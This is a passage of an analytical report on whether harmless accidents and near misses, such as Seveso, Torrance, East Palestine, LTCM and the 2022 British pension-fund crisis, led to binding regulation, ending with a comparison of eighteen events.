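By then, more than 21 months after the collision, Congress had still not enacted the requirement, though Senator Ted Cruz expected it to pass before the end of the year. Sixty-seven deaths, a ready remedy and large majorities in both chambers had not quickly produced a binding national rule.

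The deaths did make a difference, however. Within six weeks of them, the FAA closed a route at Reagan airport that its own controllers had wanted to move for twelve years. The victims' families, who have no counterpart after a near miss, also kept up the pressure on Congress, and their group organised the event at which the senators announced their deal.

Deaths can also make a regulator respond more strongly to the next near miss. After another close call with an Army helicopter in 2025, the FAA banned Army flights around the Pentagon. It had done much less after the 2013 near miss. The grounding of the MAX 9 fits the same pattern. Neither the 2025 close call nor the MAX 9 incident killed anyone, but people had recently died in a similar way or in the same type of aircraft. The runway close calls of 2023 did not follow a recent disaster of this kind, and Congress took 16 months to legislate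 in response, in a bill it needed to pass anyway. These are only three cases, and the FAA routinely issues airworthiness directives for faulty parts that have not killed anyone.

The ALERT Act would also require the FAA to promptly notify those involved in certain near misses, according to JustHelicopters. If this had been law before 2025, the Army might have learned how often its helicopters were setting off alarms in airliners.

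## Do chemical accidents that kill no one change the rules?

Chemical accidents without deaths sometimes lead to binding rules, but seldom on their own. Europe's main law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town where a toxic cloud killed nobody at the time, but an explosion in England that killed 28 people prompted much of the law's content. In the United States, a 2023 derailment that sent black smoke over an Ohio town led to a bill that Congress has still not passed. A near miss with a deadly acid at a California refinery in 2015 led to voluntary promises.

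### The cloud at Seveso

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant north of Milan owned by ICMESA, a company belonging to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Workers had stopped a batch partway through for the weekend. The top of the mixture was still hot enough to start a reaction that gave off more heat, and about six hours later the pressure burst a safety disc. A cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, drifted over Seveso and neighbouring towns.

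The harm at Seveso appeared gradually, as leaves withered, rabbits and chickens died, and children developed sores. The company took about ten days to tell the Italian authorities that the cloud had contained dioxin, and the evacuation of more than 700 people from the worst area began only on 26 July. About 3,000 animals died, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands more to keep them out of the food supply. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. Seveso therefore barely counts as an accident without casualties, and later studies found somewhat more deaths from blood and lymphatic cancers in the most contaminated zones.

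The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had no common law on industrial accidents. Its Commission proposed one in 1979, and the member governments adopted it in June 1982, six years after the accident. Companies had to identify their hazards and take precautions. Those with large amounts of listed substances also had to plan for emergencies and send the authorities a safety report, and people living nearby had to receive information about what to do in an accident. Dioxin was on the list, with a threshold of one kilogram.

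### How much did the directive owe to Flixborough?

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 workers and damaging about 1,800 houses. It was a Saturday, and far more people would have died on a working day.

The British government responded to the Flixborough explosion by appointing an expert committee on major hazards. In 1976, the committee proposed that companies holding large amounts of dangerous substances should notify the authorities and assess what could go wrong. The Seveso directive took much the same approach, so most of its design probably came from the British response to Flixborough. A 1975 explosion that killed 14 people at Beek in the Netherlands added to the pressure for common rules.

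The directive's preamble names none of these accidents and mentions only that accidents in the Community had seriously affected workers, the public and the environment. The reference to workers fits Flixborough and Beek best, while Seveso did the most harm to the public and the environment. The duty to inform neighbours also looks like a response to Seveso, where people went on living among dioxin for two weeks because nobody had told them about it.

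The deaths at Flixborough did not make the British response especially fast. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act two months later, but it was already considering the bill, which followed a 1972 report. Regulations requiring companies to notify the authorities of hazardous sites came only in 1982, the same year as the directive. Experts drew a remedy from Flixborough, and Seveso gave European governments a reason to adopt it together. Seveso alone probably would not have produced so thorough a law.

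A fire at a warehouse near Basel owned by the chemical company Sandoz is better evidence that an accident without deaths can change European law. On 1 November 1986, water used to fight the fire washed pesticides into the Rhine. The river turned red, and fish died for hundreds of kilometres downstream. Nobody died, but in 1988 the Community extended the directive to cover more chemical storage. By then the Community only had to amend an existing law, which is easier than creating one.

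### Torrance: debris beside a tank of acid

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue rules. One of its cases was an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, on 18 February 2015. A unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol was on standby for repairs. Steam was supposed to hold back flammable vapour. A worn valve no longer sealed properly, so when workers reduced the steam, vapour flowed into a device that uses electric charge to remove dust, where a spark ignited it.

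The CSB found that the refinery had reused a procedure from 2012 without properly checking whether it was safe in the new conditions. The refinery had also run equipment beyond its safe operating life, and had no reliable way to tell whether vapour was moving in the wrong direction. Four workers had minor injuries, and dust fell on homes up to a mile away.

The most alarming finding was that a piece of debris weighing about 40 tons landed within five feet of a tank containing tens of thousands of pounds of hydrofluoric acid, which refineries use to make high-octane petrol. The acid can form a toxic cloud close to the ground, and more than 300,000 people lived within three miles. ExxonMobil disputed that the acid had endangered the public and withheld documents about it, and the US Chemical Safety Board had to go to court to enforce its subpoenas.

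Residents heard the explosion and swept up the dust, but they could not see how close the debris had come to the tank. The CSB presented this finding at a public meeting eleven months later. Under Birkland's definition of a focusing event, the public and policymakers learn of the harm at the same time, so an event that becomes frightening only when investigators explain it fits poorly.

A residents' group campaigned to ban HF, and in 2017 the regional air-quality agency began work on a rule that could have phased it out at Torrance and at a Valero refinery nearby. The refineries and many of their workers opposed a ban, arguing that their acid contained an additive that made a cloud less likely, although critics doubted there was enough to help much. In September 2019, the agency's board dropped the rule and accepted the two companies' written offers to add barriers, detectors and water sprays,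 so the near miss improved the safeguards without producing binding change.

### The refinery accident people could see

An earlier accident in the same state had a different result. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. Vapour engulfed 19 workers. All of them escaped, either before the vapour caught fire or as it did. A large plume of smoke spread over the area, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks, mostly for minor complaints such as breathing problems.

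The governor set up a working group, and in October 2017 California adopted binding safety rules that require refineries to look for safer designs and study how their equipment could corrode. The explosion at Torrance happened while officials were preparing these rules and may have helped get them adopted, but the accident at Richmond had started the process.

Part of the reason Californians got a rule after Richmond but only promises about HF is probably that they had breathed in what Richmond released, while a major HF release remained hypothetical. But the remedies also differed greatly in cost. The rules after Richmond mostly required analysis and better management, whereas a ban on HF meant rebuilding or replacing a major unit. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cites estimates of $50 million to $900 million for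 doing this at a refinery. The shutdown at Torrance had already raised petrol prices across California, so officials had reason to worry about losing a refinery altogether.

### Philadelphia, 2019

What opponents of HF had warned about partly happened before the California agency made its decision. On 21 June 2019, a corroded piece of pipe broke in the HF unit of the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The piece contained more nickel and copper than the pipes around it, so it corroded faster, and nobody had measured its thickness. The leak caught fire and caused several explosions, one of which threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River.

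The CSB estimated that about 5,000 pounds of HF escaped from the equipment and more than 3,000 pounds reached the air. The release could have been much worse, but a control-room operator quickly drained most of the acid into another vessel. Fire had damaged the controls for the water sprays, and it took about 40 minutes to turn them on by hand. Five workers had minor injuries. The owner closed the refinery and filed for bankruptcy, and about 1,000 people lost their jobs.

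Unlike Torrance, this accident caused an enormous fire in a large city, released the acid itself, and destroyed a business. Yet the California board still chose voluntary commitments less than three months later. The EPA's response was more significant.

### The federal rule on chemical accidents

The EPA's Risk Management Program applies to nearly 12,000 American sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals. Their operators must work out what harm a bad release could do, take steps to prevent one and plan for an emergency. Congress ordered the programme in 1990 with disasters like Bhopal in mind. A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in that Indian city killed thousands of people in 1984.

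Since 2017, the programme has changed direction with each new president. The 2017 version followed an order that President Obama issued after a fertiliser explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) recounts that most of the 2017 version's main provisions never took effect, that a 2019 rule cancelled or changed some of them, and that a 2024 rule restored many. Each version also went to court, according to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

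The 2024 version contains the clearest federal response to the refinery accidents. It requires refineries with HF units to study whether safer technology is practicable and to adopt at least one physical safeguard or an equally protective set of measures, but it does not require them to give up HF. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), the text of the rule, refers to the Philadelphia refinery and explains that some industries face extra duties because of recent accidents and well-known safer alternatives. However, its examples of the damage a catastrophe could do are accidents that killed people: Bhopal, and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 workers.

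The record's citations of the Philadelphia accident are fairly good evidence that it influenced the rule. However, change was already under way, since in 2017 the EPA had required refineries and other plants to study safer technology. The accident probably helped to single out HF, but a change of president led the EPA to reopen the rule.

The duties fall due on 10 May 2027, but the EPA may remove them for existing plants before then. Under a rule it proposed in February 2026, only new processes would need a study of safer technology, and their owners would not have to adopt its recommendations. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

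A recent near miss does not seem to have changed the EPA's plans. Over Memorial Day weekend in 2026, a chemical tank near Los Angeles was at risk of exploding and 50,000 residents had to leave, according to *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, an LA School Report opinion article opposing the agency's proposal.

### What an accident record leaves out

The EPA bases its case for the change on the accident record. Reportable accidents across the programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Six of the 43 refineries with HF units accounted for 89 percent of the cost of accidents at such refineries. The agency concludes that most owners already manage the danger well, and that it should pursue the bad ones individually instead of burdening whole industries because of "individual incidents". It also points out that replacing one chemical with another can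 create new hazards.

These arguments are reasonable for ordinary accidents, but they give almost no weight to near misses like the one at Torrance, where the acid stayed in its tank and so added nothing to the cost of past accidents.

The effect on the EPA's arithmetic is large. At the plants covered by the strictest duties, accidents cost about $278 million a year. Studying and installing safer technology would cost them about $209 million a year. The duties would therefore pay for themselves only if they prevented

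209 / 278 ≈ 75 percent

of the losses, which the EPA considers implausible. But those losses come from ten years without a catastrophe. Suppose we add a rare disaster and assume that the duties would reduce its expected cost by the same share as the cost of other accidents. The 2024 rule puts the harm at Pasadena at about $2 billion and values each death there at a little over $10 million. At that value, 3,700 deaths, the low figure it gives for Bhopal, would cost about $38 billion.

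| Losses counted | Average cost a year | Share the duties must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded accidents, 2014–2023 | $278 million | 75% |
| The same, plus a Pasadena every 35 years | $336 million | 62% |
| The same, plus the deaths of a Bhopal every 100 years | $662 million | 32% |

No accident on the scale of Bhopal has ever happened in the United States, so the last row is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether once a century is far too high. But the case for the duties depends heavily on that rate, and near misses such as Torrance and Philadelphia are among the few sources of evidence about it. An agency that counts only the harm done is in effect assuming that the rate is zero.

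### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. An overheated wheel bearing had failed, and 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Three days later, officials feared that tank cars of vinyl chloride would explode, so they had the chemical drained from five cars and burned. Television stations around the world showed the black cloud that rose over the town. Nobody died. The NTSB later concluded that the burn had been unnecessary.

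According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026*, the train had passed three trackside detectors that showed the bearing getting hotter, but company policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late. The cause was easy to understand, and the remedy seemed obvious. Within a month, senators from both parties had introduced a Railway Safety Act. A committee approved it that May, but the full Senate never voted on it.

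The bill came close to a second chance in 2026:

- The new version would require detectors, additional safety checks and crews of at least two, according to the committee's summary and Spence (2026), in *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety*.
- In May, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that President Trump supported it and the rail industry opposed it.
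- By June, the transport bill had stalled, with rail safety among the disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026).
- In July, a leading Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, was inclined to keep rail safety out of any temporary extension, as Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*, reported.
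- In September, Congress extended existing transport policy to gain more time, according to Jeans-Gail (2026), in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*.

After the November elections, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expected work on a long-term bill to continue in the new Congress. Nearly four years after the derailment, the Railway Safety Act is still not law. Its supporters had attached their proposal to a must-pass bill, a tactic that worked for the runway provisions of 2024, but this time Congress put off the larger bill.

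Agencies, the railroads and the state of Ohio did more, though much of it was already planned.

| Response | Date | Binding? | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA order that Norfolk Southern clean up the site | February 2023 | On one company | No |
| Railroads' promise to add detectors and stop trains at lower bearing temperatures | March 2023 | No | No |
| Ohio law requiring two-person crews | March 2023 | In Ohio | The idea was older |
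| Federal rule requiring two-person crews on most trains | April 2024 | Yes | Yes, proposed in July 2022 |
| Federal rule on giving emergency crews immediate details of hazardous cargo | June 2024 | Yes | Yes, ordered by Congress in 2015 |

The rule on crews would not have prevented the derailment, because the train had three people aboard. Unions had wanted such a rule for years, and the accident gave them a better chance of getting it. The rule on cargo information is more relevant to the accident, but it also originated before the derailment. The detectors are the remedy most closely tied to the cause, but the Department of Transportation still does not require railroads to use them, according to the Senate committee's summary.

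East Palestine is therefore evidence against the idea that the law changes whenever people see a release and suffer from it. Residents saw a black cloud, had to evacuate and feared for their health, and they received far more national attention than Torrance did. That attention kept their bill under consideration through two Congresses. An investigator's account of a tank that did not break probably would not have done so. But the attention did not overcome the railroads' opposition, and the industry's quick promise to add detectors may have made a law seem less urgent.

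## What happens after a financial collapse is averted?

Nobody is physically hurt in a financial collapse, so in finance "near miss" here means a failure that would have spread to uninvolved firms and markets if someone had not contained it, usually with a rescue. After two such rescues, regulation moved in opposite directions. In 1998, a group of banks saved the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), and two years later Congress exempted from regulation most contracts of a kind the fund had used heavily. In 2022, the Bank of England stopped a crisis in British pension funds, and regulators set a new safety standard within months.

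### How Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed

Hedge funds are private partnerships that invest for wealthy people and institutions. They were largely unregulated when *Hedge Funds* (Jickling, 2006) described them for Congress. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), founded in 1994, mostly bet that unusual gaps between related prices would close. If corporate bonds looked cheap compared with Treasury bonds, it bought corporate bonds and sold borrowed Treasuries. The profit on each trade was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make more trades. It returned about 40 percent in both 1995 and 1996.

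According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors at the end of 1997 without shrinking its positions. Its capital fell from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion, so its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, rose from roughly 17-to-1 to more than 25-to-1.

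On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, and the gaps that LTCM had bet on widened everywhere at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. It then had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of

125 / 2.3 ≈ 54.

A further loss equal to 2 percent of its assets would have wiped it out. It also held derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. (Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, because the parties use it only to calculate what they owe each other.)

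LTCM's lenders and trading partners held collateral, but generally only enough to cover what it owed them at current prices. If the fund had defaulted, more than 75 firms would have tried to sell that collateral and replace their contracts at the same time, and prices would have moved against all of them. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose between $3 billion and $5 billion.

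McDonough (1998), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that losses at the firms that had dealt with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) would not alone have justified the Fed getting involved. He saw a greater danger to investors who had never dealt with LTCM. Some credit markets might have stopped working for a day or more, and ordinary businesses would have paid more to borrow.

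On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into LTCM in return for 90 percent of the fund. The New York Fed brought them together but provided no money. McDonough insisted that no Fed official had pressured anyone, although the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux* describes "considerable urging". LTCM's original investors lost most of their money, so the episode was an actual failure for them, much as Three Mile Island was for the plant's owners.

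It is hard to know how close the wider financial system came to disaster. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, Federal Reserve chairman Greenspan (1998) thought the fund's troubles might hardly have mattered 18 months earlier, when markets were calmer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), economists disagreed about whether systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure spreads through the economy, exists. The officials' judgement that the fund's collapse could threaten the wider system was reasonable, but nobody could test it once the rescue had worked.

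### What became of the recommendations?

The President's Working Group brought together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. In April 1999, it concluded that the main problem was excessive leverage. Lenders should have limited LTCM's borrowing, but this discipline had "largely broken down". The five largest American investment banks were also highly leveraged, averaging 27-to-1 at the end of 1998.

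The group made eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | What became of it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds should publish more information | A House bill made no progress after March 2000 | No |
| Public companies should disclose what they stand to lose from highly leveraged firms | The SEC was still studying this in March 2000 | Not by then |
| Lenders should manage their risks better | Industry groups published standards | No |
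| Regulators should encourage better risk management | Bank regulators issued guidelines | No |
| Capital requirements should reflect risk more closely | The international Basel II agreement, 2004 | Where countries adopted it |
| Regulators should have more power to examine affiliates of securities and futures firms | Congress acted only after the 2008 crisis | Not until then |
| Creditors should be able to settle financial contracts quickly in a bankruptcy | Congress passed this in 2005 | Yes |
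| Offshore financial centres should meet international standards | International bodies encouraged them to comply | No |

The bankruptcy provisions are the clearest case of binding change before 2008, but the Working Group had sent them to Congress in March 1998, six months before the rescue. They also protected lenders after a fund failed and did not limit how much a fund could borrow.

The House bill would have made the largest hedge funds report regularly to the Federal Reserve, which would have published much of the information. Assistant Treasury Secretary Lee Sachs supported it because lenders and investors could not restrain a fund whose risks they could not see. Crapple (2000), who chaired the hedge funds' trade association, replied that a fund could change its positions within days or hours, so a quarterly report would be out of date and might give people false confidence. Even the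 bill's sponsor, Richard Baker, had suggested that timely figures would nearly reveal trade secrets and old ones would be of little use. ProPublica's *H.R.2924* lists the bill's last major action as 16 March 2000.

Crapple was probably right that the bill would not have stopped another LTCM. The fund already reported to the CFTC, which generally received such reports once a year, and this had not helped. But the bill was a weak remedy, and his objection doesn't settle whether a limit on leverage would have worked better.

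### The case for restraint

Greenspan thought direct regulation would drive hedge funds abroad, since they needed little more than a few offices and computers, and that American officials would then know less about them. He thought it better to regulate the banks that lent to them, because banks had the skill to judge a fund's risks and their own money at stake, and bank examiners could check their work. He also thought hedge funds were useful because their trading corrected mistaken prices.

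The Working Group added that a single limit on leverage would be a poor measure of risk. A fund with high leverage and safe bonds can be less fragile than one with low leverage and speculative investments, so a limit might push managers towards riskier assets or derivatives that do not appear on a balance sheet. Sachs feared that lenders would stop checking a fund carefully if they knew the government was supervising it.

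These objections are serious, and the one about measurement is particularly hard to answer. The argument for relying on lenders is weaker, because lenders had just failed to restrain the largest fund. Greenspan acknowledged this but treated it as a rare exception. The Working Group also pointed out that a bank has reason to protect its own capital but not to limit its risks for the sake of other firms. Better risk management by each lender would therefore not fully solve the problem that had led the New York Fed to act.

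### A law in the opposite direction

In May 1998, four months before the rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for comments on whether to regulate over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties agree privately instead of trading on an exchange. Its chair, Brooksley Born, thought they were dangerous. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC feared that even raising the question would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts, and they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules. Congress did so in October, within a month of the rescue.

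The near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) led to more study of derivatives. In the Senate Agriculture Committee's *President's Working Group Report of OTC Derivatives* (2000), the committee's chairman, Richard Lugar, recalls that the request for a study came soon after the near-collapse. But he also mentions the CFTC's interest in regulating derivatives, and he wanted to give the market legal certainty.

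The result was *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), which the President's Working Group on Financial Markets published after Born had left the CFTC. The group found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulating private swaps, the main type of over-the-counter derivative, under the futures law. It also wrote that derivatives dealers had generally managed the risk of default well, though seven months earlier it had described how that kind of risk management failed at LTCM's trading partners.

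The two reports could be reconciled, since the first dealt with how much a fund could borrow and the second mostly with whether sophisticated traders needed the protections of a law written for futures exchanges. But LTCM had built up much of its risk through the contracts the second report covered, and none of the firms it traded with knew the size of its total position.

Congress broadly followed the second report in a law passed in December 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. LTCM's near collapse neither caused nor prevented this law. The pressure for legal certainty began earlier, and the exchanges wanted lighter rules for themselves.

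Later attempts to regulate hedge funds also failed. In 2004, the SEC required most of their advisers to register, but a federal court struck the rule down in 2006. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in early 2007 a presidential working group again rejected more regulation in favour of better voluntary standards.

GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) recommended that Congress consider stronger powers over the affiliates of securities and futures firms. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought many derivatives under regulation and required large hedge fund advisers to register. GAO now lists its 1999 recommendation as implemented and credits changes that followed the crisis.

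The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose ten members included Born, later called the 2000 law a key turning point on the way to the crisis, though four members dissented from its report. Hedge funds were not among the main causes. The heaviest damage came from mortgages, highly leveraged investment banks and the insurer AIG, which had sold huge amounts of protection through over-the-counter derivatives. Greenspan's restraint towards hedge funds therefore looks better than the decision to leave derivatives unregulated.

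### The British pension funds

Many British employers have promised their staff pensions that will last for decades. When long-term interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to keep those promises. Schemes buy long-dated government bonds, called gilts, as protection because they rise in price when rates fall. Many schemes had also used funds that borrowed money to buy extra gilts, a strategy called liability-driven investment (LDI).

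On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and as prices fell, the interest rate, or yield, on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point within days.

A simplified example shows why this forced the funds to sell. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own capital, borrows £200 million and holds £300 million of gilts. If yields rise by one percentage point, long-dated gilts might lose about 20 percent of their value:

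| | Gilts | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £300m | £200m | £100m | 3-to-1 |
| After yields rise by one point | £240m | £200m | £40m | 6-to-1 |
| After selling gilts to repay debt | £120m | £80m | £40m | 3-to-1 |

The fund has to sell half of its remaining gilts to get back to its original leverage, unless the pension schemes give it more money. Its sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell too. Higher interest rates had also reduced the value of the pensions the schemes owed, so most were not running out of assets. But they could not raise cash fast enough, especially smaller schemes that shared a fund with many others.

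On 28 September, the Bank of England announced it would buy long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. Its deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, later told Parliament that funds might otherwise have had to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October and had sold them all at a profit by mid-January.

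In November 2022, British, Irish and Luxembourg regulators told liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to keep the larger reserves they had built up since the crisis. In March 2023, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recommended a minimum standard, which the Pensions Regulator put into guidance the next month. Under the standard, a fund should be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, with an additional reserve for everyday risks.

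The fund in the example would fail this test. Its capital would run out after a rise of about

100 / (300 × 0.20) ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

To survive a 2.5-point rise in yields, the fund could hold gilts worth no more than twice its capital. The standard therefore limits leverage according to how sensitive the fund's bonds are to yields.

In Britain this was guidance rather than a binding rule, although regulators clearly expected funds to follow it. In April 2024, Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds were legally based, imposed a binding minimum of three percentage points. The evidence that the crisis caused these changes is strong on both tests. The regulators gave it as their reason, and no such standard was already being prepared, although the Bank had looked at the risk in 2018.

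### Why did the second rescue lead to a rule?

The British regulators already had most of the authority they needed. The Pensions Regulator could issue guidance to schemes, and financial regulators in three countries could put pressure on the funds and their managers. In 1998, McDonough reminded Congress that the Federal Reserve had no authority over hedge funds, so limiting them directly would have required a new law. Part of the British advantage came from an earlier disaster, the 2008 crisis, after which Parliament gave the Financial Policy Committee its powers.

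The way each rescue worked also mattered. Officials in New York could present theirs as a private solution to a private problem, which made a new law seem less necessary. The Bank of England had to create money to buy bonds while it was trying to bring down high inflation, and had to postpone its plan to start selling bonds. This gave it a strong reason to make sure it never had to intervene in this way again.

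The remedy was also easier to define for LDI funds. They all held similar bonds and faced the same main danger, so one number could describe how safe they were. LTCM had more than 60,000 trades in many markets, and its own risk models had failed. A rule for hedge funds would have been much harder to write, even if Congress had wanted one.

After LTCM, banks tightened their lending to hedge funds without waiting for a law, but by April 1999 the Working Group noticed that the banks had begun to relax again. In the British case, by contrast, regulators acted while the funds' reserves were still high. They mainly had to stop the funds from reducing those reserves, which probably met less resistance than demanding new money would have.

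These are only two cases, and they differ in many ways. The most important difference was probably the regulators' authority to act without waiting for Parliament, since a visible rescue and a simple remedy would have achieved much less without it.

### Does a successful rescue remove the evidence for a rule?

People who want stricter rules can argue that a rescue hurts their case by preventing the losses that would have proved it. This is partly true of LTCM. No market stopped working and no bank failed, so officials in 1999 could still conclude that there was no compelling evidence of a problem with swaps. Greenspan later interpreted the near miss as a sign of resilience, citing the events of 1998 as proof that the financial system's variety made it safer, since banks had kept lending when other markets froze.

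However, the rescue left some of the evidence intact. To defend their part in it, officials had to explain in detail how one fund could have damaged the whole economy, and the Working Group correctly identified leverage and faulty risk models as the causes. The rescue mainly removed the pressure to act. There were no ruined bystanders to campaign for a law, and the hedge funds had a well-organised trade association to oppose it.

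The British case also shows that containing a crisis can produce evidence about it. Yields fell sharply as soon as the Bank stepped in, which made it more plausible that forced selling had been driving them up. Cunliffe's estimate of £50 billion then gave Parliament a rough idea of what the Bank had prevented. In New York, the talks were private, and the public had to rely on officials' accounts of how bad a default would have been.

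A rescue can also make the next failure more likely if people come to expect another rescue. The Federal Reserve let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008. Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, Harvey Miller, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save the bank because of the Fed's role in rescuing LTCM.

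## Which features let a harmless event change regulation?

When a harmless event led to binding rules, organised groups had usually pressed for a remedy and their opponents had been too weak to block it. Fear of the technology, visible damage and an easily imagined disaster helped to draw attention, but many events with these features changed nothing. This conclusion rests on only 18 cases, so it is useful to check it against two examples that were not used to choose the features: the Swedish and French reactions to Three Mile Island, and a series of mistakes in American laboratories in 2014.

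### Eighteen events compared

The table covers the main events in nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance that killed nobody at the time. An event counts as leading to binding change if it contributed to a binding rule, order or law, even one already under way. East Palestine counts as a failure because Congress has still not passed the bill senators wrote in response, although Ohio passed a law on train crews. "Advocates" are people or groups outside the regulator, such as campaign groups, unions or victims' families.

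| Event | Suspense for days | Dreaded and unfamiliar | Easy to picture a disaster | Visible loss | Organised advocates | Weak opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding change** | | | | | | |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Seveso, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salem, 1983 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
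| Sandoz, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Richmond, 2012 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philadelphia, 2019 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| British pension funds, 2022 (binding only in Ireland and Luxembourg) | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Runway close calls, 2023 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alaska Airlines door plug, 2024 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
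| **No binding change** | | | | | | |
| DC-10 cargo door, 1972 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| LTCM, 1998 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Reagan airport, 2013 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Torrance, 2015 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **Total with change (of 11)** | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
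| **Total without change (of 7)** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Three Mile Island had all six features, so it can't show which of them mattered. East Palestine is more useful because it had every feature except weak opposition, and the railroads' resistance probably kept the rail safety bill from passing.

Suspense helps explain why Three Mile Island became famous, but regulatory change seldom depended on it. Seven of the eleven events that led to binding change were over within hours, or before the public heard of them. Dread and novelty hardly distinguish these events from the ones that changed nothing binding, since they were present in 7 of the 11 that led to change and 4 of the 7 that didn't. People generally fear reactors, but that fear made no difference at Davis-Besse in 1977 or Rancho Seco in 1978, because few people knew that anything had gone wrong.

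Events that changed rules more often involved visible loss, and more often suggested a disaster that people could easily picture. These features were not enough to change the rules in the DC-10 case, where the FAA left the manufacturer to deal with the cargo door. The runway close calls damaged nothing but still helped to change a statute.

The successes and failures differ most in whether they had organised advocates. Nine of the eleven successes had them, but only two of the seven failures did. Those two were Torrance and East Palestine, where the industry strongly opposed the remedy. Every event with both organised advocates and weak opposition led to some binding change.

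There was no outside campaign in the Salem and British pension fund cases, but people inside each regulator wanted the remedy and could get it. The controllers at Reagan airport also wanted a remedy, but they couldn't move the helicopter route themselves.

Strong opposition does not always prevent regulation either. Torrance and Philadelphia have the same entries in every column, yet California's air-quality agency accepted voluntary promises while the EPA wrote a rule. The EPA now proposes to remove that rule's main duties for existing plants, so opposition may still succeed after a rule is written.

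### Features that nearly every case had

Knowing the cause of an event and holding an official inquiry do little to distinguish the events that changed regulation from those that didn't. Investigators eventually worked out the main cause of all 18 events. Most also had an official inquiry, but the inquiries into the DC-10, Torrance, East Palestine and LTCM were thorough and still didn't lead to binding change.

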